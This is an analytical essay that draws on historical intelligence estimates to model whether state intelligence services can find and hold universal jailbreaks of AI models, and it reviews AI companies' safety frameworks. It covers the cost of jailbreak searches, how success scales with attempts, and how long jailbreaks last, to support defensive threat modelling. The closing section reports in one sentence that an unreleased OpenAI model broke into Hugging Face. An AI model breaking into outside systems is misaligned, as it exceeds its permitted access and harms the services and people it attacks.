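| Iraqi weapons, October 2002 | Chemical and biological weapons, and a revived nuclear programme | No significant stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme | They relied on old assumptions and treated missing evidence as concealment |

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which includes a 1968 review by CIA official Howard Stoertz, traces the estimates that followed. In December 1957 US intelligence agencies jointly judged that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs in service sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960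 they expected 140 to 200 on launchers in mid-1961. In September 1961 they cut the figure to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) records that the Soviets had deployed their first ICBM on only four launchers, all at one site.

The agencies had few sightings to support the figure of 140 to 200. According to the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, they based it partly on how many missiles the Soviet Union would need for various purposes. A force of 400 to 500 could have badly damaged American bomber bases, but building it in time would have taken a crash programme, and the agencies saw no sign of one. They therefore assumed Soviet leaders would settle for a smaller force that could still deter an attack. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought the Soviets wanted decisive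 superiority and would have 385 missiles on launchers by mid-1962 and 880 by mid-1964. The agencies generally agreed that Soviet industry could produce enough missiles to meet his 1962 figure, and they may well have been right, but they misjudged what Soviet leaders would choose to do. The first ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and the leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better one.

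In a briefing note drafted in February 1961, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimating office, wrote that the intelligence agencies had fairly solid evidence on Soviet missile tests, which they could monitor, but that their evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". The agencies would have preferred to give no numbers, but they did so because the threat was so important. An analyst of jailbreaks may face the same pressure from a company's managers, who need a figure for planning whether or not the evidence supports one.

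A former analyst recalls in NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that a group from several agencies reviewed the Air Force's evidence that winter. In April 1960 the group correctly reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only working Soviet ICBM site. But the official estimate hardly changed before the November presidential election, in which John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap.

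The military services also had money at stake. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, note that in 1960 the Air Force, which stood to gain the most funding if the Soviet missile force was large, expected about 200 ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. Even the lower estimate was more than ten times the true number. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting of mass production.

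Analysts finally corrected the estimate using satellite photographs and information from a Soviet colonel spying for the West. Their forecasts also improved once they could see the launch sites. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) predicted 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963, and analysts counted 105 to 120 that October.

### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

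*The Enigma of Soviet BW* (Lexow and Hoptman, 1965), an article in the CIA's internal journal, reported "no firm evidence" that the Soviet Union had an offensive biological weapons programme. The main suspected location was Vozrozhdeniya Island in the Aral Sea, which captured German files had identified as a test site. Aerial photographs showed a military establishment with apparent laboratories and five outlying sites with towers.

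Analysts first took the photographs as confirmation, then found three reasons for doubt. The grids for measuring how germs spread looked too small compared with those at American test grounds and a Soviet chemical weapons site. The island had no proper airstrip, and people seemed to be living downwind. Lexow and Hoptman added that an advanced programme "should have surfaced" in the 20 years since the war, as Soviet nuclear and chemical weapons had.

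According to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, the island was in fact the programme's open-air test site. An outdoor smallpox test there caused an outbreak in a nearby town in 1971. At its height, the programme had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff. Soviet leaders approved a large expansion only in 1971, so much of this did not yet exist in 1965. Lexow and Hoptman were therefore more clearly wrong about the island than about the programme's size.

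The CIA judged in 1969 that political considerations would strongly discourage the Soviet Union from using germ weapons first. President Nixon drew on this analysis when he gave up the American germ arsenal that year. Smithson considers the analysis badly wrong, because Soviet plans for total war included germ attacks on American targets. However, much of her evidence about those plans comes from people who worked in the Soviet programme later.

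The Soviet biological weapons programme was hard to detect because the same laboratories and fermenters can make vaccines or weapons. Many of its factories also sold ordinary medicines, and few of its scientists knew more than their own part of the work. *Under the Microscope*, a study of declassified American documents, identifies the ambiguity of these dual-use facilities as the main reason American intelligence underestimated the programme. It gives less weight to the subject's low priority and to analysts' assumption that the Soviets thought like them.

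In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, giving analysts evidence they had been unable to find. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American analysts considered other explanations, including a badly run vaccine programme, and concluded in the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Assessment* that none fitted the facts. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* later stated outright that the Soviets maintained an offensive programme.

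A secret jailbreaking team would resemble this programme more than a missile force. It would need computers and ordinary-looking accounts rather than a launch site, and the same staff could be testing their own country's models for safety.

### Iraq before 1991 and in 2002

American agencies underestimated Iraq's secret weapons work before the 1991 Gulf War. AFIO (2014), an association of former intelligence officers, recounts that advanced nuclear and other weapons programmes were discovered only after Iraq's defeat. The biological weapons programme employed only about 500 people and had good cover. For example, Iraq imported 39 tons of material for growing bacteria on the pretext that health facilities needed it. United Nations inspectors eventually forced Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons.

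A decade later the agencies made the opposite error. Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American research institute, found that before 2002 they had been broadly right about Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes but had overestimated its chemical and biological weapons. Early in 2002 they still thought the 1991 war and the inspections had destroyed most of Iraq's capacity. They had no direct evidence of remaining chemical or biological weapons, but judged that some stocks could still exist. In their October 2002 estimate, on which Congress relied when it voted to authorise war, they concluded that Iraq had such weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

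After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, investigators found no significant chemical stockpiles, no biological stockpiles and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed to find out what had gone wrong, wrote that US intelligence agencies had been right about little except the range of Iraq's missiles. RFE/RL reported that Laurence Silberman, one of the commission's chairmen, blamed assumptions from 1991 and a lack of new information. A Senate inquiry blamed "group think" and poor analytical methods.

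Analysts had missed so much before 1991 that they had good reason to suspect Iraq of concealment in 2002, and this probably made them slower to consider that it had little left to conceal. Saddam Hussein's habits also made Iraq harder to judge. In 1984 he told his officers that threatening to use a weapon could achieve more than using it. His remark, like Khrushchev's boasts, is a reason to give little weight to what a government claims it can do, or to hints from an intelligence service or a hacker about having a secret jailbreak.

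### Faults that recur

Mirror imaging, the assumption that the other side thinks as you do, can make an estimate too high or too low. In 1959 American analysts overestimated how many Soviet missiles would be aimed at the United States. They also expected the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles, which mostly threatened Europe, to level off at 250. By October 1963 they had identified about 675 such positions, including some for a newer, longer-range missile, and they admitted that they had difficulty understanding why the Soviets wanted so many.

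Mirror imaging at first led analysts towards the truth about Soviet germ weapons. They assumed that the large American programme would have prompted a Soviet one, and it probably did help to prompt it. But they then doubted what they saw on the island, partly because it did not look like an American test ground. An American analyst of jailbreaks could wrongly assume that every foreign service wants to break the most capable American model, or that a service would go about it as an American red team does.

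Missing evidence caused trouble in all these cases. Estimators of Soviet missiles decided that a lack of firm evidence did not mean a lack of missiles, which was reasonable while they could see little of the country. As with a clean test of an AI model, a search that finds nothing is stronger evidence if it was likely to find something. Suppose ten missile sites exist and photographs cover 5% of the places where they might be. The chance of missing all ten is then about 60%, so finding none is weak evidence. If the photographs cover half of those places, the chance falls to about one in 1,000. By September 1961 the agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas, so photographs that showed no missile sites had become strong evidence.

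Nobody knows the equivalent figure for jailbreaks, because an AI company may fail to recognise an unfamiliar technique in its own records. Assuming that the company would have noticed repeats the mistake of 1965, and treating its silence as a sign that an adversary is hiding skilfully repeats the mistake of 2002.

People can also mistake a worst case for the expected case. The figure of 500 missiles was at first something the Soviets could achieve, and Iraq's leftover weapons were at first stocks that could still exist. Both possibilities were worth planning for, but officials and the public took them for findings, which is easy to do when a report drops a qualifying word or a reader skips it. Keeping the threat model in a separate document from the intelligence estimate makes this mistake less likely.

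### Counting German tanks

Analysts can estimate hidden weapons very accurately when the other side leaves the right kind of evidence. During the Second World War, economists at the American embassy in London used serial numbers on captured German equipment to estimate how much Germany was producing. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes the work, which covered tanks, tyres and rockets.

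If tanks carry consecutive numbers starting at 1, and the captured ones are a random sample, then the usual estimate of the total is

total = *m* + *m*/*k* − 1

Here *m* is the highest serial number found and *k* is the number of tanks captured. If an army captures five tanks and the highest number is 60, the estimate is 60 + 60/5 − 1 = 71. The 55 unseen numbers below 60 fall into five gaps, averaging 11 each. The gap above the highest number is probably about as large, so the estimate adds 11 to 60.

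The method also gives a range for the answer. There must be at least 60 tanks, and a reasonable upper bound is about 107, because if there were more, the chance that five random tanks would all be numbered 60 or below would be less than 5%.

Statistical Consultants Ltd reports that, for June 1940 to September 1942, ordinary intelligence based on watching factories and counting tanks in battle put German production at about 1,400 tanks a month. The estimate from serial numbers was 246, and German records seen after the war showed 245. Applying the formula was easier than interpreting the serial numbers. The economists first had to work out how each manufacturer's numbering system worked, as the blog Stratigery's *Economic Intelligence* points out.

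Jailbreaks have no consecutive serial numbers, so finding one does not reveal how many came before it. Published jailbreaks are also not a random sample of what an intelligence service holds, because the service decides what to hide and other people do the publishing. It is also unclear what to count, since one idea can produce thousands of prompts. The nearest substitute for serial numbers is a count of duplicate bounty submissions. If bounty hunters keep finding the same few techniques, there are probably not many more that people like them would find.

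### Words for probability and confidence

Without a formula, an analyst has to express a judgement in words, which readers may misunderstand. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, gives the example of an officer describing an aerial photograph. The officer says that it shows a new airfield, that the airfield is "almost certainly" military, and that the other side could easily lengthen the runways and might do so. The first statement is a fact, the second is a judgement with high odds, and the third gives no odds. Kent wanted analysts to use a few fixed expressions, each with an agreed numerical meaning.

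The CIA did not adopt Sherman Kent's numerical odds for words such as "probable" at the time, but readers did interpret many of these words differently. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey in which readers generally agreed on the meaning of "probable" and a few similar words but disagreed widely about many others.

American intelligence agencies now have a common scale for expressing likelihood. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), lists two sets of seven terms and instructs analysts to choose one.

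| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |

A former practitioner recalls in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments he had written or edited used the scale, which he finds restrictive and cumbersome. But printing the percentages beside the word takes little effort and saves the reader from looking them up.

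Confidence is separate from probability. It describes how good the evidence is and how easily new information could change the estimate. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The same analyst might estimate a 50% chance that an intelligence service has a universal jailbreak, but with low confidence, because one good source could change the figure to 10% or 90%.

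Probability and confidence are easy to confuse. Wheaton's *Looking at the Fine Print* criticises a sentence in an American estimate on Iran that states a level of confidence but no probability. According to National Intelligence University, the Iraq estimate of October 2002 used levels of confidence without explaining them. Since 2007 the directive has required analysts to give the basis for their confidence. It also tells them to name, where appropriate, the signs that would make a judgement more or less certain.

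### Testing competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed a method to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their first idea. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes the method in eight steps. In outline, the analyst puts all the plausible explanations and the evidence in a grid, then marks which evidence is inconsistent with each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it is the strongest. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between them.

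If no company has reported a state using a universal jailbreak on the company's best model, this could be because no state can do it, because some state can but has no need to, or because some state is doing it unnoticed. The lack of reports is consistent with all three explanations, so it does little to show which is right, though it is tempting to treat it as evidence that no state can do it.

Heuer calls the method "surprisingly effective", but experiments have given it little support. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with others from the same intake who had not, using a problem with known probabilities. Those using the method gave less coherent probabilities and were slightly less accurate. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel,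 2019) reports an experiment in which 50 analysts were randomly assigned to use the method or not. It found only mixed evidence that the method reduced the bias it is meant to counter.

One likely reason is that the method ignores how probable each explanation was initially. Dhami and colleagues note that its answers can therefore differ from those of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. Most governments have no leading AI company and few skilled jailbreakers, so for a government chosen at random, the explanation that it lacks the capability should start with a high probability, which the grid doesn't give it. The tests were short and used artificial problems, so writing down rival explanations may still help with messier ones. An analyst would do better to keep the list of explanations but replace the tally of inconsistencies with explicit probabilities.

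### A bad judgement and a better one

Here is a badly worded judgement about jailbreaks:

> State actors could possibly jailbreak leading AI models, and there is high confidence that this represents a serious threat.

No event could prove this statement wrong. It doesn't specify a state, model, subject or period, and "could possibly" covers any probability above zero. The high confidence is attached to the word "serious" instead of to a probability. A manager who is already worried will read the statement as a warning that the jailbreak has happened.

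A better version might read:

> If a Russian or Chinese intelligence service assigned ten skilled people with ordinary customer accounts to find a universal jailbreak for hacking requests on GPT-5.5, as first released, they would likely (55–80%) succeed within three months. Confidence in this estimate is low. British government experts found one in six hours, but OpenAI gave them help that a hostile service would lack. If a similar team without that help failed in three months, the probability should fall.

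The range illustrates the form of the judgement, and another analyst might defend a different one. But a colleague can now disagree with a particular part of the judgement, such as the size of the team or the allowance for OpenAI's help, and an experiment could test it. The judgement covers only ability. Whether a service has tried needs a separate probability, and the British result provides hardly any evidence about that.

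## A worked estimate with numbers

Suppose a company sells a closed model, Model M, and an analyst wants to know whether a particular foreign intelligence service can get past the model's safeguards on hacking. Outsiders have searched for a universal jailbreak and found none. Two red teams have found narrower jailbreaks that each unlock one dangerous behaviour. The model, the service and most of the inputs are invented.

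| Input | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the failed search for a universal jailbreak | $42,600 | Derived from FAR.AI's figure for Fable 5 |
| Chance that the service's methods can work at all | 0.6, with a range of 0.3 to 0.9 | Invented |
| The service's spending on the search | $1 million a year | Invented |
| Average life of a secret jailbreak | 3 months | A guess, in line with a life of months rather than years |
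| Narrow jailbreaks found by the first team, the second team and both | 20, 15 and 3 | Invented |
| Narrow jailbreaks the service finds | 2 a month | Invented |

### A search that finds nothing

The simplest assumption is that finds follow a Poisson process, which means they arrive at random, at a steady average rate per dollar spent. If the rate is λ finds per dollar, a search costing *S* dollars finds nothing with probability e^(−λ*S*). This is 5% when λ is about 3/*S*, so 3/*S* is the 95% upper limit on the rate. For Model M, the limit is one find per $14,200.

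That is FAR.AI's published figure for Fable 5, which is already a limit on the average cost of a find. Multiplying it by three gives the cost of the search, *S*, as $42,600.

An upper limit does not show how likely the service is to succeed. For that, the analyst needs a starting assumption about the rate. A common choice when little is known is the Jeffreys prior, which gives each rate a weight proportional to 1/√λ and so favours low rates. After the failed search, each weight shrinks by the factor e^(−λ*S*). Averaging over all possible rates gives the chance that a budget of *B* dollars produces at least one find:

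P(at least one find) = 1 − √(*S* / (*S* + *B*))

The formula assumes that the service's methods can succeed against Model M with enough attempts, which may be false. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports automated attacks in which a large share of harmful requests never succeeded in 100 attempts. To fit these results, the paper's model had to include a separate group of requests with no chance of success. The analyst should therefore multiply the formula's answer by the probability that the service's methods can work at all. The last two columns of the table use 0.3 and 0.9 for this probability.

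| Cost of failed search | Service's budget | Chance of a find if the methods can work | With 0.3 | With 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $42,600 | $100,000 | 45% | 14% | 41% |
| $42,600 | $1 million | 80% | 24% | 72% |
| $14,200, by mistake | $100,000 | 65% | 19% | 58% |
| $14,200, by mistake | $1 million | 88% | 26% | 79% |

The failed search is also evidence about whether the methods can work. Suppose the analyst first thought there was an 80% chance that they could, and that a search of this size would miss half the time even if they could. The failure should then lower the 80% to 67%. The 0.3 or 0.9 has to be the probability after this adjustment. The adjustment should be smaller for a service whose methods differ from the searchers', because the failure is weaker evidence about what that service could do.

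The starting assumption matters a lot when there are no finds to outweigh it. If the analyst gave every rate equal weight, the chance of a find would be *B* / (*S* + *B*), which is 70% for a budget of $100,000 and 96% for $1 million. Neither assumption is clearly correct, so a careful estimate should include both results.

The estimate also has to account for expert skill in both budgets. An expert-designed attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Suppose an expert's attacks are ten times as likely to succeed on Model M. A service that spends $100,000 on experts then gets the equivalent of $1 million in random search, and its chance rises from 45% to 80%. But Timm and colleagues also tried 500 expert attacks on Fable 5 without success. If the same happened on Model M, those attacks should count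 as 5,000 random ones, which raises *S* sixfold to $255,600 and lowers the chance to 55%. Counting expert skill only in the service's budget would therefore exaggerate its advantage.

### How success grows with more attempts

A fixed success rate describes most attacks poorly, because some requests succeed quickly and others almost never do. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, ran three kinds of automated attack on two models, using 159 harmful requests. They used 100 attempts at each request to predict what share of requests would succeed within 1,000 attempts. One method treated each request's success rate in the first 100 attempts as its true rate. Its predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average, because it assigned zero probability of success to any request that had failed all 100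 times.

Their own method allows for requests of varying difficulty and missed by only 1.7 points. It uses the rule

share broken after *N* attempts = 1 − (1 − share broken after *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

where α is a number fitted to the data that is larger when the remaining requests yield faster. If 60% of requests yield within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 84% should yield within 1,000. An early lead can also be misleading. One of the attacks did worse than another on the first attempt and had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

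The prediction depends on assuming a particular pattern of difficulty, which the data cannot fully confirm. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that results from *n* attempts per task do not, in general, determine the success rate beyond *n*, however many tasks the researchers include. If a share *q* of requests has resisted *n* attempts, then

*q*^(*k*/*n*) ≤ share still resisting after *k* attempts ≤ *q*

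With 40% of requests still failing after 100 attempts, anywhere from 0.01% to 40% could still be failing after 1,000. The low figure is correct if every request is equally hard, and the high one if the remaining requests are impossible. The full pattern of successes usually narrows the range, but it may still be wide. Singh and Singh tested this on mathematics and programming problems for which researchers had already recorded 10,000 attempts each. Using only 16 attempts per problem, they estimated the failure rate at 1,000 attempts with an uncertainty that ranged from a factor of 1.5 in one set of results to more than 2,600 in another.

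Researchers also disagree about the shape of the curve. The rule used by Feng and colleagues keeps α constant however many attempts an attacker makes. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) finds that α drifts upwards, so attacks on the last requests succeed sooner than a fixed α would predict. His model, fitted to at most 100 variations of each prompt, correctly predicted results at 10,000. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) report that one family of attacks turns slow growth into exponential growth. Biroli suspects that such exponential growth can be a side effect of small test sets, because once only the hardest request is left, its fixed rate determines the rest of the curve. He tested small open-weight models, so it is unclear how well his result applies to a model with several layers of safeguards.

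The formula for Model M already includes some diminishing returns, because averaging over many possible rates makes a large increase in budget less effective than it would be at a known rate. When *B* is much larger than *S*, ten times the budget cuts the chance of failure by a factor of about three, which matches the rule of Feng and colleagues when α is 0.5.

Neither the formula nor these studies cover an attacker who learns from each failure. Biroli explicitly excludes such attacks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) also leaves them out. It uses a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, and for misuse, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. An intelligence service's experts would change their approach when something failed, so their rate of discovery could rise over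 time. It could also fall as they run out of obvious ideas or the company closes their accounts.

*Risk Under Pressure*, which measures attackers' effort in computing work instead of attempts, found that the effort needed for an attack varied up to about fivefold between kinds of harm on a single model. The $42,600 figure for the search of Model M therefore applies only to hacking.

### Unseen jailbreaks from two teams

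The two teams found 32 different narrow jailbreaks, since they had three of their 35 finds in common. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from a similar overlap. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. A small overlap suggests a large population. If the first team finds *n*₁ jailbreaks, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* are the same, the Chapman estimate of the total is

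total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

For Model M this gives a total of 21 × 16 / 4 − 1 = 83 jailbreaks, so 51 remain unseen. With only three shared finds, the estimate is very uncertain. Two would have given 111, and four would have given 66. The standard 95% range goes up to about 140, and the total can't be below the 32 already known.

A related rule doesn't need an estimate of the total number of jailbreaks. *STADS* (2018) borrows it from ecology to judge how much a software test has missed. The chance that the next observation is something new is roughly the number of things seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. The two teams made 35 finds between them, and 29 of those were jailbreaks the other team missed, so the chance that a third team's next find is new is about 29/35, or 83%. The Chapman estimate implies 61%, because 51 of its estimated 83 jailbreaks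 are unseen. The 83% is probably too high, since each team records a jailbreak only once, however often it comes across it.

The estimate of 83 is probably too low, because some jailbreaks are much easier to find than others and both teams will tend to find the easy ones. Suppose Model M has five easy jailbreaks and 320 hard ones. The first team finds four of the easy ones and 16 of the hard ones, and the second finds three and 12. If each team's finds are otherwise random, the teams should share about 2.4 easy jailbreaks and 0.6 hard ones. That makes three in total, as in the example, so the Chapman estimate is still 83 even though the true number is 325.

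Other errors push the estimate up. If the teams agree to search in different places, they will share fewer finds than chance would produce. They may also describe the same jailbreak so differently that nobody notices the match. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) mentions an equivalent problem in wildlife studies, where errors in genetic tests create "ghost" animals that researchers never catch again. Judging matches too loosely lowers the estimate, because it counts different jailbreaks as the same one and inflates the overlap.

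The size of such errors is hard to judge from the results. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a more elaborate overlap method on records of AI agents' actions for which he knew the true totals. When the records lost entries independently, the 95% range contained the true total about 95% of the time. He then made losses a fifth more common among actions that one of the records could never show. The range was barely wider, but it contained the true total only 19% of the time. Theodoro concludes that researchers have to check the method's assumptions by examining how they collected the records, because they can't tell from the estimate whether an assumption is false.

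*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method for software flaws found by automated testing, because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw and the finds are not independent. A count of jailbreaks has both problems. The model also has to stay the same throughout the comparison. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version of the method for software in which one team leaves the flaws it finds unfixed to see whether a second team finds them too. A company that did this with Model M would have to leave known jailbreaks working for weeks, so it might prefer to run the comparison before release.

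Even a perfect count would cover only what people like these two teams could find.

### The secret stock

The number of working jailbreaks a service holds depends on how fast it finds them and how long they last. Once finds and losses balance,

stock = finds per month × average life in months

If the service finds two jailbreaks a month and each works for an average of three months, it has about six working jailbreaks at any time. If they lasted an average of 6.9 years, like the software exploits in the RAND study, it would have about 166.

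The larger figure can't be right for a new model, because the stock would take decades to get close to it. If every jailbreak faces the same risk of failing each month, the stock after *t* months is

stock after *t* months = *r* × *L* × (1 − e^(−*t*/*L*))

where *r* is the number of finds per month and *L* is the average life in months. A year after Model M's release, a service whose jailbreaks last 6.9 years would hold about 22, compared with six if they last three months. A stock of 166 would also be twice the 83 jailbreaks that the two teams' results suggest exist. That estimate may be too low, but a service that keeps searching one model will eventually run short of new finds, and the formula ignores this.

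The bounty programme 0DIN tests its catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model, which provides some real figures on how long jailbreaks last. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of the jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. If the catalogue stayed the same, 70% of the working jailbreaks survived the first change of model and 12% survived the second. Assuming a new model every three months and no fixes between releases, a jailbreak would last ten months on average at the first survival rate and a little over three months at the second.

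These lifetimes are rough estimates. The US government's order cut short the test on Fable 5, so more than 11 jailbreaks may have worked. 0DIN also sells a product that runs such tests. The catalogue contains jailbreaks that people have already reported, so an intelligence service's secret ones would probably last longer.

### Before publication, after publication and after the fix

The service's chance of holding a working universal jailbreak on a given day depends on both its search and the life of what it finds. Older finds have mostly stopped working, so what counts is how much the service spends during one average life. If *b* is its monthly spending and *p* is the chance that its methods can work at all, then

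P(holds a working jailbreak) = *p* × [1 − √(*S* / (*S* + *bL*))]

A service that spends $1 million a year spends $250,000 in three months. With *p* at 0.6, its chance of holding a working universal jailbreak is 37%, which is "unlikely" on the American intelligence scale. Its chance of finding at least one during the whole year is 48%. Both figures assume that the service is searching.

Suppose a researcher publishes a universal jailbreak for Model M, including the full method. Unless something prevents the service from using the technique, the analyst might put the chance that it can jailbreak the model at 95% or more until the company fixes the weakness.

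If the researcher withholds the method, the analyst still learns that a universal jailbreak exists. Suppose the researcher spent $7,400, bringing the total cost of all known searches to $50,000, and that the service could use similar methods. Then *p* becomes 1, and the exponent in the formula rises from 0.5 to 1.5 because one search has now succeeded. The estimate rises from 37% to 93%.

This jump is too large if other people searched and failed without reporting it. Twenty such searches at $50,000 each would bring the total cost to $1.05 million for one find and lower the estimate to 27%. The analyst would then have reason to think the service less capable than before the news, because the failures would outweigh the one success.

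After the company fixes the weakness, the estimate depends on how many other jailbreaks the fix blocks. The table assumes that the fix removes a certain share of all universal jailbreaks, both those the service already has and those it hasn't found yet.

| Moment | Chance that the service holds a working universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Before publication | 37% |
| After publication with the full method | 95% or more |
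| After publication without the method | 93% |
| After a fix that removes 50% of universal jailbreaks | 85% |
| After a fix that removes 90% | 46% |
| After a fix that removes 99% | 7% |

A fix that removes 90% of the jailbreaks makes Model M much safer, but the estimate is still higher than it was before publication. This is because the earlier estimate included a 40% chance that the service's methods couldn't work at all, which the discovery ruled out. The service may have been just as capable before publication without the analyst knowing it.

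New searches of the fixed model that find nothing can lower the estimate again, but slowly. After the 90% fix, a $100,000 search would lower it from 46% to 41%, and a $1 million search would lower it to 21%.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and shows what happens to the 37% estimate from before publication.

| Input | Low value | Estimate | High value | Estimate |
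|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the methods can work at all | 0.3 | 19% | 0.9 | 56% |
| The service's yearly spending | $100,000 | 12% | $10 million | 52% |
| Average life of a jailbreak | 1 month | 25% | 12 months | 48% |
| Cost of the failed search | $14,200 | 46% | $255,600 | 17% |

Spending moves the estimate slightly more than *p* does, but only because it varies over a wider range. Its high value is 100 times its low value, compared with three times for *p*. Doubling the service's spending raises the estimate from 37% to 43%, while raising *p* by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, raises it to 56%. The estimate can never exceed *p*, however much the service spends. For a service with $10 million a year, the estimate is 26% if *p* is 0.3 and 78% if *p* is 0.9. For a rich state, the most important input is therefore *p*, the chance that its methods can work at all, which is also the hardest input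 to measure. For a small state with $100,000 a year, the estimate stays below 20% even if *p* is 0.9.

The result also depends on the prior for the rate. Giving every rate equal weight, instead of using the Jeffreys prior, raises the estimate from 37% to 51%. The service's chance is below 1% if all four inputs in the table take their least favourable values for the service, and 87% if they take their most favourable. An analyst who reports 37% for Model M should also give that range and state that confidence is low.

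A company could replace some of the invented inputs with measurements. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose plotting how many harmful requests each red-teamer gets answered over time, then extending the curves to predict what they would achieve with more time. The company leaves the red-teamers' accounts open during the test. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the company adds that time to the results. The curves would show whether attackers succeed faster as they learn or more slowly as they run out of ideas, so the analyst wouldn't need to assume a fixed rate.

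Their example concerns amateurs with less than $30,000, and it requires red-teamers who are more capable than the attackers they stand in for. A company may struggle to find people more capable than an intelligence service's, but it could come closer by giving experts months to adapt their attacks to its own model. If they found a universal jailbreak using only ordinary accounts, *p* would be close to 1 for any service with similar people. If they failed, *p* should fall more than it would after a short automated search failed.

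## Changing a company's threat model

A company that learns of a jailbreak will usually fix the weakness. It also has to decide whether to change its threat model, which is harder because estimates of what a state can do are very uncertain, and preparing for a stronger adversary costs money and inconveniences customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish frameworks describing the dangers they prepare for, but these are more useful against amateurs and criminals than against states.

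### What companies promise now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, comes closest to a standard for states. It lists dangerous abilities that AI models might reach, with Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry for each. Once models can dramatically speed up research, it recommends that developers show convincingly that neither using the product nor stealing the model's files would make a catastrophe much easier to cause, even for attackers "backed by top-tier states". But Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans at this level include experimental security research and in-house testers who are better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty hunters combined. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what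 it expects from future models.

The recommendation for known chemical and biological weapons is that developers should be able to show that individuals and fairly small teams gain little from the model. For new ones, it is that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities, and a modest state programme could fit that description. The list has no separate entry for hacking, although most public evidence about states concerns it.

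Earlier versions of the policy covered a narrower range of attackers but were firmer about what would happen if protections fell short. One required protection against misuse and theft by non-state adversaries. The security standard at first excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but in May 2025 Anthropic excluded all state-backed insiders. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. It moved away from that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a copy of its announcement, also cites a RAND report that robust protection of a model's files against states is "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

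OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company argue that malicious users won't cause severe harm because they can't get dangerous help, because monitoring will stop them in time, or because only trustworthy people have access. Its examples of malicious users are professional hackers and terrorists, and its provisions on safeguards set no separate standard for states. One test it suggests measures red-teamers' success relative to the resources they use. OpenAI could extend this test to states by giving the red-teamers more resources. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

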